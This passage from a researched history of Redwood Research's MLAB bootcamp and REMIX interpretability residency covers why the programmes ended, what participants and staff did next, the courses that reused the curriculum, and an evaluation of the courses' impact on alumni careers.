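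Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, largely agreed about growth. He called trying to scale up too quickly "the most important error that we've made so far" and said that Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about it several times. He blamed it partly on Redwood lacking a clear enough idea of the research it wanted to produce. He was writing mainly about staff and management and did not mention REMIX, but his point applies at least as well to the residency. He disagreed about the value of the research and regarded causal scrubbing as Redwood's most significant output at that point.

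Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected to how the critics judged research. Discussing the earlier attempt to stop a model from describing injuries, he argued that almost any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight, and that Redwood's mistake was taking too long to notice that its approaches weren't working. REMIX looks better by this standard than it did to the critics, since trying out parallel research was a reasonable experiment. But the standard also makes it harder to excuse bringing in a large group in January, after doubts had arisen.

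Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who was mentoring newcomers himself, mostly disagreed that Redwood's money would otherwise have gone to better projects. He thought grantmakers lacked time and context more than funds. He liked a suggestion to give grants to 20 early-career researchers and call each of them once a month, but he was not sure they would do good work without mentorship, though he thought the monthly call might be enough. If he was right that mentors were scarcer than money, Redwood could not fix REMIX's main weakness by paying for more places.

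### Why there was no third MLAB or second REMIX

Redwood never published a reason for ending either programme, but the reason for ending REMIX is fairly clear. The residency existed to produce more of a kind of research that its organisers no longer thought very promising, and by the spring of 2023 Redwood was planning to move on to other work.

Why MLAB stopped is harder to explain, because it taught general machine learning skills that Redwood still needed, and participants had rated it very highly. When a reader asked in autumn 2022 whether REMIX was replacing it, the answer was "No concrete plans one way or the other." Redwood later wrote on its website only that it had no plans for another round, though it still invited people to sign up for news.

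The most likely reason the programmes stopped is that Redwood no longer had the people or attention to spare. Shlegeris, Nadeau and MacLeod had all worked on both programmes, so REMIX took up much of the time a winter MLAB would have needed. By March 2023 the research team was down to about ten people, according to the critics, and Thomas wanted a smaller and more stable organisation. One participant in the summer round was impressed by the course but still thought it was "plausibly a distraction from the core mission".

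A lack of money may also have contributed, though this is a weaker guess than the shortage of staff time. The critics reported that Redwood never received a $6.6 million grant awarded by FTX's charitable fund, and a free course that includes travel and housing is an obvious thing to cut. But Redwood still had Open Philanthropy's support, and no one at Redwood has publicly connected the lost grant with MLAB.

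## What participants and teaching staff did next

### Redwood's hires and ARC Evals

Redwood hired three participants and three TAs from the first MLAB, according to Buck and Nadeau. It also made an offer to a fourth participant, who instead took a non-alignment job elsewhere in effective altruism. Six hires were a lot for an organisation that had ten staff the previous October.

Only about nine of the 28 participants were free to take a full-time job. If Redwood's four offers all went to people in that group, it tried to hire nearly half of them. Some offers may have gone to students willing to leave university, but the rate is high either way.

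These figures date from May 2022, and Redwood published none for the August round. Buck and Nadeau added that "several participants" were by then working full time on alignment, probably including the three at Redwood. It is unclear how long the recruits stayed. Redwood's anonymous critics counted around ten departures by March 2023 but did not say whether any of those people had come through MLAB.

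ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, also found staff through Redwood. In spring 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that three of the team's employees and two people on work trials had come through Redwood's "community building", the team's biggest single source of hires. The commenter was almost certainly Beth Barnes, who founded the team, since the same account was also used to post the team's job advertisements and later to raise money for METR, the independent organisation the team became. She warned readers that she was socially very close to Redwood.

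Those five people may not have attended MLAB or REMIX, because Barnes also counted anyone who had applied to Redwood or worked there. Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, may well be one of the three employees. MATS's *Lawrence Chan* dates his job at ARC Evals to January 2023 and lists earlier research at Redwood, but mentions neither programme. METR's *Haoxing Du* records a similar move by another Redwood researcher, who has since left METR. ARC Evals also worked from Constellation in its early days, so its staff would have met many of Redwood's people even without the courses. The comment is good evidence that Redwood was a useful place to recruit from, but gives little indication of how much the courses contributed to that.

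### Participants' careers

Barnes attended MLAB and called it the best learning experience she had ever had "by a fairly wide margin". She had already worked at DeepMind, so MLAB improved her knowledge of machine learning but did not bring her into AI. By July 2024 she was METR's head of research (Filan, 2024, *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*). METR tests models and examines developers' arguments that their models are safe. In an early job advertisement, the team explained how developers could use its tests. A company could promise that once a model reached a certain level of ability, it would not train a larger one until it had met a matching standard of alignment.

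Dane Sherburn came to MLAB earlier in his career. His MATS profile lists a degree in mathematics and computer science at Imperial College London, then MLAB, then MATS in the summer of 2022, so he must have attended MLAB's January round. MATS gave its 31 fellows five weeks of online preparation and eight weeks of supervised research in Berkeley. Sherburn worked on getting language models to criticise their own step-by-step reasoning in arithmetic. He later joined OpenAI, but the profile is undated and doesn't describe his job there. He is a success for both programmes, though how much each contributed is unknown.

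The young quantitative trader who had not expected to change careers now works on safety at an AI company. Shlegeris says in his podcast with Greenblatt that he learned this when he ran into the man years later. Of the known cases, this one looks most like a career change. But Shlegeris also says that, in hindsight, a safety job at an AI company would have paid better than the hedge fund. The trader stayed out of the field in 2022 because of pay, and he may have joined later partly for the same reason.

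Michael Hanna's time at REMIX is the best documented of any participant's. He was in Berkeley in January and February 2023, a few months into a doctorate, and had already published research on language models. REMIX taught him the techniques of mechanistic interpretability and led to a paper he wrote with colleagues on how GPT-2 compares numbers, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted that September. He later designed and taught a week-long master's workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the University of Amsterdam. He would have been a researcher anyway, but REMIX seems to have had a lasting influence on what he researched.

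### Greenblatt and MacLeod

Shlegeris recalls that Redwood moved Greenblatt to research soon after he arrived, so he may have taught less of MLAB than planned. Greenblatt began with pure theory about adversarial training, which he says "didn't go anywhere", and then worked on interpretability.

Greenblatt now thinks the field neglects some ambitious research, and he gives two main examples in the podcast. The first is decoding how models reason. Current models often write out their reasoning in English, so people can roughly follow it, but future models might instead reason in long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Greenblatt wants researchers to train a decoder to translate those numbers, so that people could see which options a model had considered and why it preferred one of them. Few current models reason in numbers in any detail, so researchers have little to practise on.

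Greenblatt's other example is predicting how training data affects behaviour. Suppose a developer adds some examples halfway through training and wants to know how the model's answers to an unrelated question will change. The only exact method is to train the model again, which is far too expensive for a large one. Greenblatt proposes testing cheaper methods on small models, where researchers can do the retraining and compare each prediction with the result. If the methods worked, they might eventually help researchers work out what goals a deceptive model would be likely to have.

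MacLeod has worked on technical recruitment for FAR.AI and on capability evaluations with METR, and has tutored people one-on-one as they prepared for jobs in AI safety, according to *Chris MacLeod*.

### Courses that reused the material

Rio P advertised the Oxford version of MLAB for 23 September to 7 October without giving a year. It was probably 2023, because MLAB did not exist before 2022 and, according to the announcement, someone had condensed the curriculum "last year". The organisers planned for two or three TAs and gave three of the ten teaching days to transformer interpretability. They covered housing but paid for travel only within the UK, so the course would have been much cheaper to run than Redwood's.

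The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) based the curriculum of its first two rounds on MLAB and a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) reports on the second round, which ran in London for six weeks in May and June 2023 and also used feedback from the first. Participants wrote code in pairs, as at MLAB, and worked through neural networks, transformers, reinforcement learning and training on many GPUs. ARENA allowed at least 240 hours for this, about twice as long as MLAB, and ended with research projects. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the GPT-2 numbers paper as a Redwood intern, mentored one of the projects.

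ARENA's results give some support to Shlegeris's belief in building things from scratch. The material on transformers and interpretability, which began with participants building a transformer themselves, got a median score of 9 out of 10 for being well structured. The material on large-scale training got 5. Some participants complained that this part relied on software libraries that hid the details they needed to understand. The organisers planned to have people write more of the code themselves, but they also thought they had tested the weaker chapters less thoroughly, which could explain part of the gap.

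Other courses then borrowed from ARENA. By September 2023, another training programme, ML4Good, had asked to use some of ARENA's material, though this may not have included anything that originally came from Redwood. Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx) used ARENA content in its two-week course in the summer of 2025, so students were still learning from exercises much like Redwood's more than three years after the first MLAB. The organisers said participants would build the small version of GPT-2 and replicate a paper or two, such as Redwood's work on the Bob and Alice sentences. They were also inviting people to register interest in future rounds.

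Redwood now trains newcomers through MATS, where eleven of its staff, including Shlegeris and Greenblatt, are listed as mentors for the Redwood stream. Redwood asks for fellows who are already fast at machine learning experiments. MLAB taught beginners that skill, but Redwood now leaves that teaching to others.

### How much difference the courses made

Shlegeris says that many MLAB participants, "maybe the majority", now work on AI safety, but that MLAB obviously wasn't the reason in a lot of cases. He was speaking from memory, and Redwood has published no list of participants or their jobs. But he knows many of them and works in the same small field, so his estimate is probably not wildly wrong.

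Even an exact count would not measure the course's effect, which depends on what the same people would have done without it. Suppose 16 of the first 28 participants now work on safety. MLAB changed the careers of ten people if six of the 16 would have ended up there anyway, but only two if 14 would have.

Many of the participants who took AI safety jobs would probably have done so anyway. Redwood favoured strong programmers with an interest in alignment, who were unusually likely to find safety jobs whether or not it admitted them. It was therefore selecting people partly for the outcome that the organisers later counted as success. The field also had many more jobs by 2025 than in January 2022. The participants whose later careers are public are mostly those who stayed in AI, since someone who went back to an unrelated job has little reason to list a three-week course on a professional profile.

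*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) followed up 342 alumni of another alignment course, AI Safety Fundamentals, using their online profiles and a survey. It found 123 working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, only 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career when they applied. The organisers believed that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. So although more than a third of the alumni worked on safety, the most convincing cases of the course changing someone's career made up only about 6% of alumni. The course may also have helped many of the other 85, but they were already interested, and nobody can tell how many would have entered the field anyway.

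Asking participants directly is not much better, because people are not very good at judging what they would have done without a program. At ARENA, most said they could not otherwise have learned the material on transformers and interpretability, and rated this at 8 out of 10, but McDougall and O'Rourke acknowledge that other courses and online resources were available.

Redwood could have got a better answer by choosing at random among about equally strong applicants to the first round, which had many, and then, a few years later, comparing those who attended with those who did not. Even then, the groups would have been too small to detect a modest effect. With 28 people in each group and about half of them ending up in safety, the two shares would have to differ by roughly 26 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

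Counting career changes can also understate how useful a course was. Someone who would have joined the field anyway, but now runs experiments twice as fast, isn't counted among the people whose careers MLAB changed, even though helping such people was Shlegeris's main aim. Barnes may be an example, as may the summer participant who got "a moderate amount" out of the course and thought it would have been much more useful a year or two earlier. That participant's comment suggests that beginners gained the most.

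How much the six people Redwood hired from the first MLAB added to its research also depends on who would otherwise have got the jobs. They made only a small difference if Redwood would have hired others nearly as good, but a much larger one if it would have left some of the posts empty, which is plausible given how few candidates there were in 2022.

MLAB most likely made people who were already heading towards AI safety more capable, and got some of them there sooner. The testimony about learning is stronger than the evidence of changed careers, and it fits the kind of people Redwood admitted. A few participants may well have changed direction because of the course, but the trader's is the only possible case anyone has described in detail, and it has another plausible explanation.
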